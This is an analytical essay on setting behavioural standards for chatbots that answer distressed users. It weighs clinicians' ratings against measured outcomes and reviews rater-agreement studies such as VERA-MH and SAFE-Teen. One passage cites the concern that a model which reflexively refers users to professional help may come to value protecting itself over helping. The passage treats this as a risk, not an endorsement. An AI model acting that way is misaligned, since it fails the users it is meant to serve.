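# Expert judgment or observed outcomes as the source of behavioural safety standards for AI

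## What a behavioural standard is and where it can come from

A behavioural standard for an AI system is a stated rule or scoring scheme for how the system should act in a kind of situation. Developers train and test their models against such standards, and regulators can hold developers to them. Some standards are easy to write because anyone can check the result, such as whether a program runs. Standards for conversations with people in distress are harder to write, and companies have to set them although nobody has long experience of how a chatbot's replies affect people. They can ask experts what a good reply looks like, or they can measure what happens to people afterwards and infer which replies are good.

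Suppose a user who has been asking a chatbot about bad sleep writes, late at night, "I don't see the point of any of this any more." The user may mean a job, the sleep advice, or being alive. Somebody must decide which of two replies is the standard. Reply A gives the number of a crisis line at once. This puts a trained human within reach, but a user who meant the job may feel brushed off, and a user who meant suicide may close the window. Reply B asks directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, and keeps talking. This may find out what the user meant, but it keeps a person who may be in danger talking to a machine.

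### Rubrics, outcome labels and two kinds of quality

A behavioural standard can be as short as "Ask directly before you refer." A rubric is a fuller standard, a written list of things to check when scoring a reply, often with point weights. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave psychiatrists a rubric with eight five-point scales. Two covered safety (the severity and likelihood of potential harm), and six covered quality, including empathy, correctness and the practicality of the next steps. A rater using it might mark reply B up for listening and reply A up for offering a step the user can take. Other rubrics are written for a single conversation. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built with 262 physicians, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark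 for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

An outcome label is a record of what happened to a person after an AI reply, used by a developer to mark the reply as good or bad. If the user was in crisis two weeks after the reply, the developer marks it as bad, even if it would have scored well on a rubric. The criterion is the result the standard is meant to achieve, which here might be fewer crises within 30 days.

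Reliability is how far raters agree with one another, or with themselves on another day. Validity is how far a score tracks the thing it is supposed to measure. Scores can be reliable without being valid. If ten clinicians all preferred reply A, on Monday and again on Friday, but users who received it did worse than users who received reply B, the clinicians' scores would be highly reliable but invalid as a guide to how users fare. The reliability of expert ratings is also in doubt, since Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists who shared a rubric often disagreed.

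### How a standard gets into a model

Developers can train a chatbot to follow a standard in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A variant called direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. Developers can also use a rubric, which a person or another language model applies to each reply item by item, with the total serving as the reward. Another option is to use written principles, as in constitutional AI, where training draws on the model's own assessments of replies against a text that people wrote. Jafari and colleagues cite research in which about 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a special domain.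 A handful of clinicians can therefore set how a chatbot answers very many people.

The training process does not require ratings from experts. A developer could replace them with outcome labels, and the model would learn to give whatever replies preceded good results.

### Who sets the standards now

Developers currently set the behavioural standards for their models, with clinicians advising. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its current general document, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution*, written mostly by Askell and Carlsmith, favours cultivating good judgment over imposing strict rules. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions and acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but warns that they fail to anticipate every situation. One of its examples is directly relevant to reply A. A model that learns always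 to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even where this does the person no good, might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. Besides affecting users, a rule may therefore change how the model behaves in replies the rule was not written for.

Anthropic also issues narrower guidelines, which Askell and Carlsmith justify partly by what the company can see across many conversations, including the practical consequences of different approaches. Observation therefore already plays some part in the process, alongside in-house judgment. For its suicide and self-harm protocol, the company cites in-house expertise, outside partners, evidence-based frameworks and observed use. Under this protocol, Anthropic shows a banner with crisis services when its detection system flags a message, while Claude stays in the conversation and encourages the user to seek human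 support. This puts something like reply A in the interface and leaves part of reply B to the model. The choice between the replies becomes less stark, but someone still has to decide what the model should say next and whether an ambiguous message should trigger the banner at all.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on October 29, 2026. This version groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document. According to OpenAI's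 *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the result.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) also complains that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases because several considerations already dictate their answers. The message about not seeing the point is a hard case because values such as minimising harm and acting with care support either reply.

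OpenAI relies on clinicians to help set its standards for mental health. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that cut replies falling short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open test, released that September, which more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. OpenAI also says the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of its principles for users under 18.

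The figure of 65 to 80 percent is based on how far the model's replies were from the standard. It is good evidence that the model came closer to what OpenAI and its experts wanted, but it does not show whether the people who received the new replies came to less harm.

### Three decisions in one question

Asking whether reply A or reply B is the standard runs together three decisions, which call for different kinds of evidence.

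Someone has to decide which results matter. A company could aim for fewer suicide attempts over a month, less immediate distress, or the user's freedom to talk about despair without a machine steering the conversation. These aims can conflict. Referring everyone might prevent a few deaths but drive away many people who only wanted to talk, and no amount of data can determine how to weigh one effect against the other. OpenAI makes a similar point about the Model Spec in general, saying that models often operate where there is "no one morally correct answer" and that greater intelligence does not supply the missing values.

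Whether a behaviour produces the chosen results is a question of fact. For a given kind of user, reply A leads to fewer crises than reply B, more, or the same number, regardless of what anyone feels or knows about it. Some of these effects are better understood than others. Transluce, a non-profit research group, worked with over 30 clinical experts to define 14 behaviours on which it tests chatbots with simulated users in crisis. It describes half of them as clinically validated, with a well understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half as exploratory, such as helping with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide.

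Even when everyone agrees on the aim and agrees that asking directly serves it, raters may disagree about whether a particular reply does so. If a model answers, "You're not going to do anything silly, are you?", one rater may count that as asking directly and another may not. The score can also depend on how much of the conversation the rater sees, since a remark that looks ordinary alone may read differently after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI says that it trains ChatGPT to take account of such context.

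The dispute over whether to rely on expert judgment or observed outcomes is mostly about questions of fact. It also affects scoring, because outcomes can be used to score a reply without anyone reading it. It does not directly concern the choice of aims. A clinician has no special authority over how much a stranger's privacy is worth, and someone has to decide which outcomes to count.

### The chain of alignment

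*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking the public only about objectives and asking experts which rules would achieve them. It gives the example of Alice, a member of the public who rates chatbot replies to a user in a health crisis. Alice wants the user to survive and prefers the replies that she predicts will help. If she predicts badly, her ratings misrepresent what she wants. Two people who want the same thing may also appear to disagree because they expect different consequences.

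Konya and colleagues tried this on three kinds of mental health query, including high-risk ones. For each kind, about 300 Americans discussed which outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid and which values should constrain it. A language model condensed their statements, seven mental health experts refined the wording, and about 300 more people voted. An objective was kept if it had over 75 percent support overall and over 66 percent in the least favourable demographic group. Support for the finished sets ran from 96 to 98 percent. In an earlier process, the public voted on an actual mental health policy and support reached 76 percent. The researchers suspect that the separation explains the difference. That is plausible, but part of the gain may come from how general the objectives are, because few people will vote against one such as the user avoiding impulsive actions.

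The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of query. For every rule and every objective, they judged whether following the rule would make the objective more or less likely. The share who said "more" minus the share who said "less", averaged over the objectives, became the weight of the rule. A language model graded how far a reply followed each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the score of the reply was a weighted average:

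score = sum of (adherence × weight) ÷ sum of weights

Two of the rules for high-risk queries show how this would work on the example. One requires the model to acknowledge the user's distress immediately, and the other requires enough detail for the user to act on a recommendation at once. Suppose reply A half breaks the distress rule (−0.5) and fully follows the detail rule (1), while reply B does the reverse. If the weights are 0.6 for distress and 0.3 for detail, reply A scores 0 and reply B scores 0.5. Swapping the weights would swap the scores. These adherence grades and weights are invented, but the real weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, so a difference this large is possible.

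In the test, the scores agreed well with the experts' overall assessments of 65 replies. The correlation was 0.841, and the score would rank a reply that the experts judged to serve the objectives above one that they judged not to about 96 times in 100. Setting all the weights equal lowered the correlation by only about 0.01, so the weights made little difference overall, though they could decide a close pair. For the high-risk queries, the experts' forecasts of which rules would help had almost no correlation (0.006) with how well each rule tracked their overall verdicts. That figure is uncertain because there were so few replies, but it does not support the forecasts.

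The proposal leaves open how well expert assessments predict what happens to users, the link that matters most for the choice between expert judgment and observed outcomes. Konya and colleagues call the expert assessments their "ground truth", and nobody in the study measured what happened to a user. The high correlation shows that a machine can apply the experts' rules much as the experts would. In their mathematical appendix, the value of an action is the public's support for each objective multiplied by how much the action changes that objective's probability. The formula requires the best available predictor of that change, which they say is human experts for now, but it could also use an estimate from outcome data.

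The public ranked the objectives, but the weights average over them equally, so the ranking does not affect the score when objectives conflict. The method also assumes that each rule works independently, but a crisis number may help a user who has first had the chance to explain their situation and put off one who has not. The people sampled were also unusually positive about AI, with 19 percent more concerned than excited, compared with 52 percent in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey.

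### The two positions

People who favour relying on experts argue that a company has to respond to the user before it can see the results of either reply. The results that matter most are also rare, slow to appear and hard to trace to one message. Clinicians already know a good deal about people in crisis. They can give reasons that others can inspect and correct, and they can reason about situations that have not yet occurred. Some of what makes a reply right, such as honesty with the user, does not depend on its results. Basing the standard on outcomes also means that some people will receive the worse reply until there is enough data to tell which one it is.

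Those who would rely on outcomes answer that if the experts have guessed wrong, people receive the worse reply anyway and nobody finds out. An expert who says that reply B is safer is predicting the consequences of a kind of conversation that no profession has observed for long, and in decades of research on prediction, simple formulas have generally matched or beaten professional judgment. Agreement among experts would not help if they shared the same mistake. By OpenAI's count, more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, so a mistaken rule can affect far more people than any single clinician's error could. If the standard is meant to reduce crises, someone eventually has to count them to find out whether it does.

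## Whether anyone is an expert in how an AI should act

Relying on experts assumes that somebody already knows how an AI system should answer a distressed user. Psychiatrists have long experience of people in crisis, but rating a chatbot's reply is a different job from treating a patient. How much of their skill carries over depends on how people acquire skill, which psychologists have studied in many occupations.

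### When practice produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose rapid judgments were often right. When they compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. A professional's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough that present cues correlate with later outcomes, and the professional has had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback.

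Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that an infant is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back, and the result then shows whether they were right. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, but researchers who took them through specific cases identified a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature. Stock traders do not meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

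People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments like this, in which experience builds false intuitions.

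In other fields there may be little to learn, even with long practice. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, found that experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the forecasters, because history on that scale is too complex to predict.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, proposes that competence depends on knowledge, personal traits, thinking skills and strategies, but emphasises that it also depends on whether the task has suitable characteristics. Skill tends to develop when the thing being judged is stable, outcomes are predictable and feedback is available. In Shanteau's review, livestock judges, astronomers and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges, intelligence analysts, clinical psychologists and psychiatrists performed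 poorly. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise is real but emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

Nurses and physicians appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Professionals and the people watching them both have trouble seeing where the skill ends. A developer therefore has to ask whether psychiatrists are skilled at each thing it wants them to judge, rather than whether they are experts in general.

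### A psychiatrist compares the two replies

Suppose a psychiatrist has to choose between reply A, the crisis number, and reply B, the direct question about suicide.

Some of the psychiatrist's knowledge carries over almost unchanged. If the user adds that the neighbours are sending messages through the radiator, the psychiatrist will recognise possible psychosis and see that a reply should not affirm the belief. If the user asks how many sleeping tablets are safe, the psychiatrist knows the dangerous dose or can look it up. That figure comes from other people's measurements of what the drug does, not from the psychiatrist's intuition. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, so they don't count against experts who report such evidence.

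Choosing between reply A and reply B takes a different kind of knowledge, namely how each would affect the person who wrote the message. A psychiatrist who asks a patient about suicide in person can see at once whether the patient opens up or withdraws. Kahneman and Klein accept that psychotherapists may get ample feedback on short-term judgments like this one, but they describe the feedback on therapists' long-term failures as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

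Someone rating chatbot replies lacks even short-term feedback. Jafari and colleagues point out that clinicians normally draw on body language and a long history, while a rater has only an isolated piece of text, and that existing guidelines are for clinicians managing care over time. The rater never learns whether the user wrote back. Rating a thousand replies might make a psychiatrist quicker and more consistent, but it could not correct a mistaken belief about how the replies affect users.

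Clinical experience may even mislead. A clinician who refers every worrying patient elsewhere will hear of few deaths, whether or not the referrals help, because most of those patients would have lived anyway. Patients who felt dismissed may not come back. The clinician could become confident in reply A much as the physician on the typhoid ward became confident in those hunches.

The people are different too. Patients reach a psychiatrist because somebody already thinks they need one, whereas anyone can write to a chatbot. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, show how much this matters. Take a warning sign that is ten times as common among people who go on to harm themselves as among people who do not. Then:

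odds of self-harm given the sign = odds without knowing about the sign × 10

Among patients discharged from hospital after self-harm, about 16 percent harm themselves again within a year. A warning sign that multiplies the odds by ten raises that probability to 66 percent. In the general population the yearly figure is about 1.5 percent, and the same sign raises it only to about 13 percent. Chatbot users who write that they see no point probably fall somewhere between these groups, but nobody knows where. A psychiatrist who has learned from hospital patients that a phrase usually means danger may therefore be wrong about most of the people who type it to a chatbot, even if the judgment is right for those patients.

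A psychiatrist can also change their approach when a patient reacts badly, whereas a standard sets the approach in advance for millions of users, including those who were only talking about their job.

### Suicide prediction as a test of practice

Clinicians have assessed suicide risk for decades, so their record is some guide to whether practice alone makes people accurate. The best-known evidence is *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), a meta-analysis by Joseph Franklin, Jessica Ribeiro and colleagues. They pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research, with 3,428 estimates of how well a risk factor predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved over the 50 years. No broad category of risk factor did much better than the others.

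Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017) put the accuracy of single risk factors in predicting suicide attempts at an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.58. The AUC is the probability that a predictor will rank a randomly chosen person who later attempted suicide above a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

However, Franklin and colleagues tested risk factors rather than clinicians. A clinician can combine many factors with an impression of the patient, but few of the 365 studies examined factors in combination. The result mainly concerns Kahneman and Klein's first condition, because it suggests that the cues available to clinicians are weak, at least individually. Franklin told Social Work Today (2016) that thousands of clinicians rely on this research every day.

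*Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, by Woodford, Spittal and colleagues, combines eight evaluations in which hospital staff sorted patients by risk using their own judgment, without a scale or form. Across 22,499 predictions, about 14 percent of the cases ended in further self-harm or a suicide attempt. Staff had rated as high risk only 31 percent of the patients who later harmed themselves. Of the patients they rated high risk, 22 percent went on to harm themselves. Some high-risk patients may have avoided harm because they received extra care, but Woodford and colleagues calculate that even the most effective therapy would not have changed these figures much.

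Putting more patients in the higher-risk group did not make the label more accurate. In one of the eight evaluations, staff put two-thirds of cases in that group and caught 85 percent of the repeats, but the label was right only 22 percent of the time. Specialist training made no obvious difference either. In a British study, high-risk ratings were correct 21 percent of the time when they came from emergency department staff and 20 percent when they came from mental health professionals. The comparison is rough because the two groups did not assess exactly the same patients, but if years of psychiatric practice had taught people to see who would come to harm, one would expect the mental health professionals to have been right more often.

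Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022) found somewhat more skill in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, a later study of 1,818 psychiatric patients in one Boston emergency department. The treating clinician estimated how likely each patient was to attempt suicide, and the patient filled in a questionnaire. A model using the clinicians' answers had an AUC of 0.67 for attempts within a month and 0.60 for attempts within six months. The questionnaire alone reached 0.76 and 0.77, and adding the clinicians' answers barely improved it. Nock and colleagues call the clinicians' assessments "not much better than chance", which seems fair for the six-month result but harsh for the one-month result. The exact figures are uncertain because at least about a third of the patients missed each follow-up survey.

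The most favourable evidence for clinicians comes from *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021), which covered only deaths by suicide. When clinicians judged the risk, the odds of suicide were 4.7 times as high in the higher-risk group as in the lower-risk group. The figure for machine learning was 11.6, but the estimates were so imprecise that the difference could have been due to chance. Clinicians therefore know something about who is at risk, but too little to act on for an individual patient, since across all the methods that followed patients forward in time, fewer than 3 in 100 people in a high-risk group died by suicide.

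Part of the difficulty is that rare events are hard for anyone to predict. Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 machine-learning studies covering 35 million records and concluded that the algorithms were also not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who should get treatment. But the Boston questionnaire picked up regularities that the clinicians had missed in the same patients, so some prediction was possible. Weak cues and poor feedback probably both contributed to the difficulty.

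All this is about judging who is in danger. A psychiatrist comparing two replies must also judge which one would reduce the danger, and clinicians have had even less opportunity to check whether those judgments are right.

### The case that the conditions are met

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same research. They say that important tasks in healthcare diagnosis, intelligence analysis, law, finance and the evaluation of sensitive content arguably meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because these fields contain real regularities, professionals spend years learning them, and the work provides feedback. They also argue that experts notice different things from other people. A novice reading an AI reply about a medical condition may focus on its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it gets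 the urgency right and whether its confidence fits the evidence.

They accept that unaided judgment is often poor, and read the research that began with Paul Meehl's 1954 comparison of clinicians and formulas as a reason to turn expertise into explicit procedures. Their method starts with interviews, adapted from those researchers held with the neonatal nurses, in which senior experts explain their verdicts on actual AI outputs. A small group turns the interviews into written standards. Other experts apply the standards to a set of replies, a senior expert settles disagreements, and engineers adjust an automated judge until it reproduces the resulting labels.

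The results are good by the study's own measures. The researchers measured agreement between two experts with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts scored 0.83 on classifying the sources that a reply cited, 0.69 on whether a source was state-controlled, 0.72 on whether a reply was politically neutral, and 0.65 on the direction of any political lean, just under the researchers' threshold of 0.67. The automated judge also matched the experts' detection of bad sources much more closely than did judges that AI coding agents had built without expert guidance.

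All these figures come from news reporting. Whether a broadcaster is state-controlled is a fairly stable fact that an expert can look up, so it is the sort of task Shanteau would expect people to do well. Goldfarb and colleagues have not yet built the healthcare version and say each new field needs its own experts and standards. They also acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that another equally qualified panel might have set different targets. Goldfarb and all four co-authors work at Forum AI, which sells this kind of evaluation, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

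Goldfarb and colleagues also read the expertise research generously. Shanteau lists intelligence analysts among the poor performers, and Kahneman and Klein name intelligence analysts, finance professionals and psychotherapists as people whose long-term judgments get poor feedback. Goldfarb and colleagues do not explain what feedback an evaluator of sensitive content would receive. They cite Tetlock's later finding that "superforecasters", who used structured methods and regular calibration, did much better than unstructured experts. But those forecasters found out whether the events they had forecast took place, whereas Goldfarb and colleagues calibrate their panels on cases that other people have already scored.

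The interviews with the neonatal nurses were useful because blood tests had shown that the nurses were often right. Similar interviews with psychiatrists about reply A and reply B would produce a clear account of how they choose, and structure would make the choice more consistent. But if the psychiatrists wrongly believe that reply A is safer, the automated judge will apply that belief to every conversation it scores.

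Goldfarb and colleagues have a better argument for independence. A company has an interest in passing its own tests. Outside experts can catch errors it would rather not find, even if they cannot predict how users will fare.

### What experts can vouch for

A single rubric can mix criteria that rest on very different grounds. The examples below are invented, but a standard for crisis conversations might contain criteria like them.

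| Claim behind the standard | What experts have to go on | How far they can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| This dose of a drug is dangerous | Measurements of what the drug does | Fully, within the limits of the measurements |
| These statements may be signs of psychosis | Practice with patients whose condition later became clear | Well for the signs, less well for how often they mean psychosis among chatbot users |
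| A helper should ask directly about suicide | Professional guidance and patients' reactions in person | As good practice between people, with its effect when a machine asks still uncertain |
| Giving a crisis number first leads to fewer crises within 30 days | Cases in which the clinician rarely learned what followed | Only as an informed guess |
| Asking directly should earn twice as many points as giving the number | A forecast of effects combined with a view of what matters | As a guess, and partly a choice of values |

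An informed guess can still be the best thing available. Kahneman and Klein note that experienced clinicians may predict better than novices but worse than a statistical model. A psychiatrist's preference for reply B could therefore deserve more weight than a software engineer's, even if it isn't reliable. Research on what happens to users can also move a claim up the table.

Experts' confidence is a poor way to tell these claims apart. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. A developer would learn more by asking how an expert would have found out about a mistake. Doctors who misjudge a dose often see the consequences, but a psychiatrist who has wrongly preferred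 reply A for years may never have had reason to doubt it.

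## How far experts agree when they rate AI replies

Experts who cannot foresee how a reply will affect a user might still agree on what a good reply looks like, and a developer needs at least that agreement. If two psychiatrists score the same reply differently, what the chatbot learns depends on which of them rated it. Several studies published in 2026 measured how far clinicians agree, and found agreement ranging from worse than chance to good.

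### Measuring agreement

The percentage of ratings that match is a poor measure of agreement, because raters who call nearly every reply safe will agree most of the time whatever they are reading. Researchers therefore use statistics that account for how much the ratings vary overall.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies:

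ICC = variance between replies ÷ (variance between replies + variance from raters and error)

Suppose the true differences between replies have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1.0, and differences between raters and random error add 0.5. The ICC is then 1.0 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. If the same raters score replies that are all about equally good, with a variance of only 0.2, the ICC drops to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 0.29, even though the raters have not become any worse. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent.

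Averaging several raters' scores increases the ICC because their errors partly cancel. With three raters, the error variance falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, and the ICC of the average is 0.86 for the varied replies and 0.55 for the similar ones.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

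Suppose two clinicians each call 90 of 100 replies safe, and they disagree on 14. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, they would have disagreed on about 18, so alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.22, even though they agreed on 86 percent of the replies. If each had called 50 replies safe, chance would have produced about 50 disagreements, and 14 disagreements would give an alpha of 0.72. Researchers often treat 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value and 0.80 as good. A negative alpha means that the raters disagreed more than chance would predict.

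In the standard statistical model, the correlation between ratings and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. Ratings with an ICC of 0.29 could therefore have a correlation of no more than 0.54 with later crises.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The lowest figures come from a January 2026 study by Jafari and colleagues. They wrote messages from imaginary users with conditions such as psychosis, depression and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) produced 90 replies each. Three board-certified psychiatrists scored all 360 replies on the eight five-point scales without knowing which model wrote each one. Before scoring, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

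The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a reply stated the chatbot's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. With all the scales pooled, it was 0.269, so only about 27 percent of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.223 to 0.556, which is still poor to fair.

The experts disagreed most about replies on the gravest topics. On average, a rating was 0.60 points from the panel's mean for replies about suicidal thoughts and for replies about hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Ratings of 3, 4 and 5 would give an average distance of 0.67, and ratings of 4, 4 and 5 would give 0.44, so the difference between topics is modest, though unlikely to be due to chance. Seven of the ten replies that divided the panel most concerned suicide or self-harm.

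In interviews afterwards, the three psychiatrists described different outlooks. The first put safety first and generally passed any reply that would not hurt anyone. The second cared most about whether the user would seek help, and warned that a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat. The third stressed cultural context and how little information a chatbot has about a user's circumstances. A reply that gave only a crisis number might satisfy the first psychiatrist but worry the second.

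The widest gap was over whether a reply should state the chatbot's limits. The culture-minded psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the reply explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. The safety-minded psychiatrist accepted a reply that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, and scored 1.69 points higher on average. Alpha on this scale was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one rater scored high, others scored low. However, a consistent difference in strictness alone can make alpha negative, even if the raters would rank the replies in the same order.

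The wording of the scale may have contributed to the disagreement. A reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and 4 if it states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that has no disclaimer but sensibly suggests seeing a doctor fits neither description. Separate yes-or-no questions about the disclaimer and the referral would probably have brought the scores much closer, though the psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether a missing disclaimer matters.

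The scores also match the interviews less closely than Jafari and colleagues suggest. On their printed rubric, a 5 on the harm scales means no foreseeable harm, so the culture-minded psychiatrist, who gave high marks on both scales, apparently saw the least danger. Jafari and colleagues interpret those marks as a sign that this rater saw the most. Differing outlooks are still a plausible explanation for much of the disagreement, especially over disclaimers.

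Similarity between the replies probably explains some of the rest. On the harm scales, each psychiatrist's average was between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, which left little room for scores to differ from one reply to another, as in the example with a variance of 0.2. But similarity between replies cannot explain a gap of 1.69 points between two people rating the same ones.

The panel also had only three members, all trained in the United States. With so few raters, one unusual rater can lower every figure. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, meaning it shows that such disagreement can happen but not how common it is. They later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference session on the study, and the answers on safety, empathy and correctness split almost evenly, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026).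 A poll at a talk is weak evidence, but it makes it less likely that the panel's disagreement was a fluke.

### Studies with higher agreement

Clinicians agreed much more when they used VERA-MH, an open test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating about 75 percent of the time.

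The VERA-MH rubric covers whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, keeps the conversation supportive and respects the limits of an AI. Raters judged each of these using specific items on a 30-item form, and the most serious fault they found determined the rating. The rubric requires at least one direct question about suicidal thoughts when there are signs of risk, and specific crisis resources when the risk calls for them. A chatbot that only gave the crisis number (reply A) would fail on asking, and one that only asked and kept talking (reply B) could fail on guiding the user to care. Raters using VERA-MH don't have to choose between the two replies, because the rubric's developers had already decided that a good conversation should include both.

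The rule that one serious fault determines the rating also produced some stark disagreements. When two clinicians differed, the most common combination was "Best Practice" from one and "High Potential for Harm" from the other (27.5 percent of disagreements).

All six raters worked for Spring Health, the mental health company behind VERA-MH. They trained for the task and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have inflated the raters' agreement, and that nobody yet knows whether VERA-MH scores relate to what happens to real users.

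The clinicians who worked on *SAFE-Teen*, a test released in November 2026 in which chatbots talk with simulated teenagers, had more varied backgrounds, including schools, hospitals, community services and private practice. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) refined the test's 22 criteria over 11 rounds of review with clinicians. Ten clinicians then rated 30 conversations, with three clinicians rating each one, and their alpha was 0.55. They disagreed mostly about whether a criterion applied. For example, clinicians might disagree about whether "I don't see the point of any of this any more" counts as a sign of suicide risk. They also found it hard to agree on how to balance asking about risk against raising worries that the teenager did not have, which is close to the choice between reply A and reply B.

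An automated judge scored 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots and found a failure rate of 43.3 percent. The rate fell to 24.9 percent when the chatbots were told that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. The judge matched the majority verdict of a group of clinicians 91 percent of the time, but most of those verdicts were that a criterion did not apply. On the 58 verdicts where both the judge and the majority rated the reply itself, agreement (alpha) was 0.66. The improvement is fairly convincing because the same judge scored both conditions, but a different group of clinicians might have set criteria that made both rates higher or lower.

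Agreement on a broad scale was again low in SIM-VAIL, an audit of nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*). To check their automated scores, the researchers recruited 27 doctors online to rate single exchanges on a slider from 1 ("Safe and appropriate") to 10 ("Clearly harmful"). On the 104 exchanges that at least two doctors rated, the doctors' scores correlated at only 0.41, and the ICC was 0.31.

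The low correlation is unlikely to be due to the replies being similar, because the researchers chose exchanges from all ten levels of the automated score. Differences in how harshly the doctors rated can't explain it either, because the researchers subtracted each doctor's average before calculating the correlation. However, most of the doctors did not state a specialty, so specialists might have agreed more.

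| Study | Raters | What they rated | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 single replies | Eight broad five-point scales | ICC 0.087 to 0.295, alpha −0.203 to 0.209 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 doctors, mostly of unstated specialty | Single exchanges | One ten-point slider | ICC 0.31 |
| Mock and colleagues | 10 clinicians from varied settings | 30 whole conversations | 22 criteria, each not applicable, met, partly met or missed | Alpha 0.55 |
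| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians from one company | 90 whole conversations | 30 specific items, leading to one of four ratings on five dimensions | Alpha 0.77 |

The studies differ in too many ways to show how much each difference matters. Specific items leave less to interpretation than a scale for empathy, and a whole conversation gives raters context that a single reply lacks. The VERA-MH conversations also varied widely in quality. Clinicians chose each of the three main ratings 24 to 34 percent of the time, and a spread like that tends to raise alpha. SAFE-Teen also had detailed criteria and whole conversations, but its clinicians came from different workplaces and agreed less. This suggests that some of the agreement on VERA-MH came from its clinicians sharing an employer, although the many SAFE-Teen criteria that did not apply probably also lowered that study's figure.

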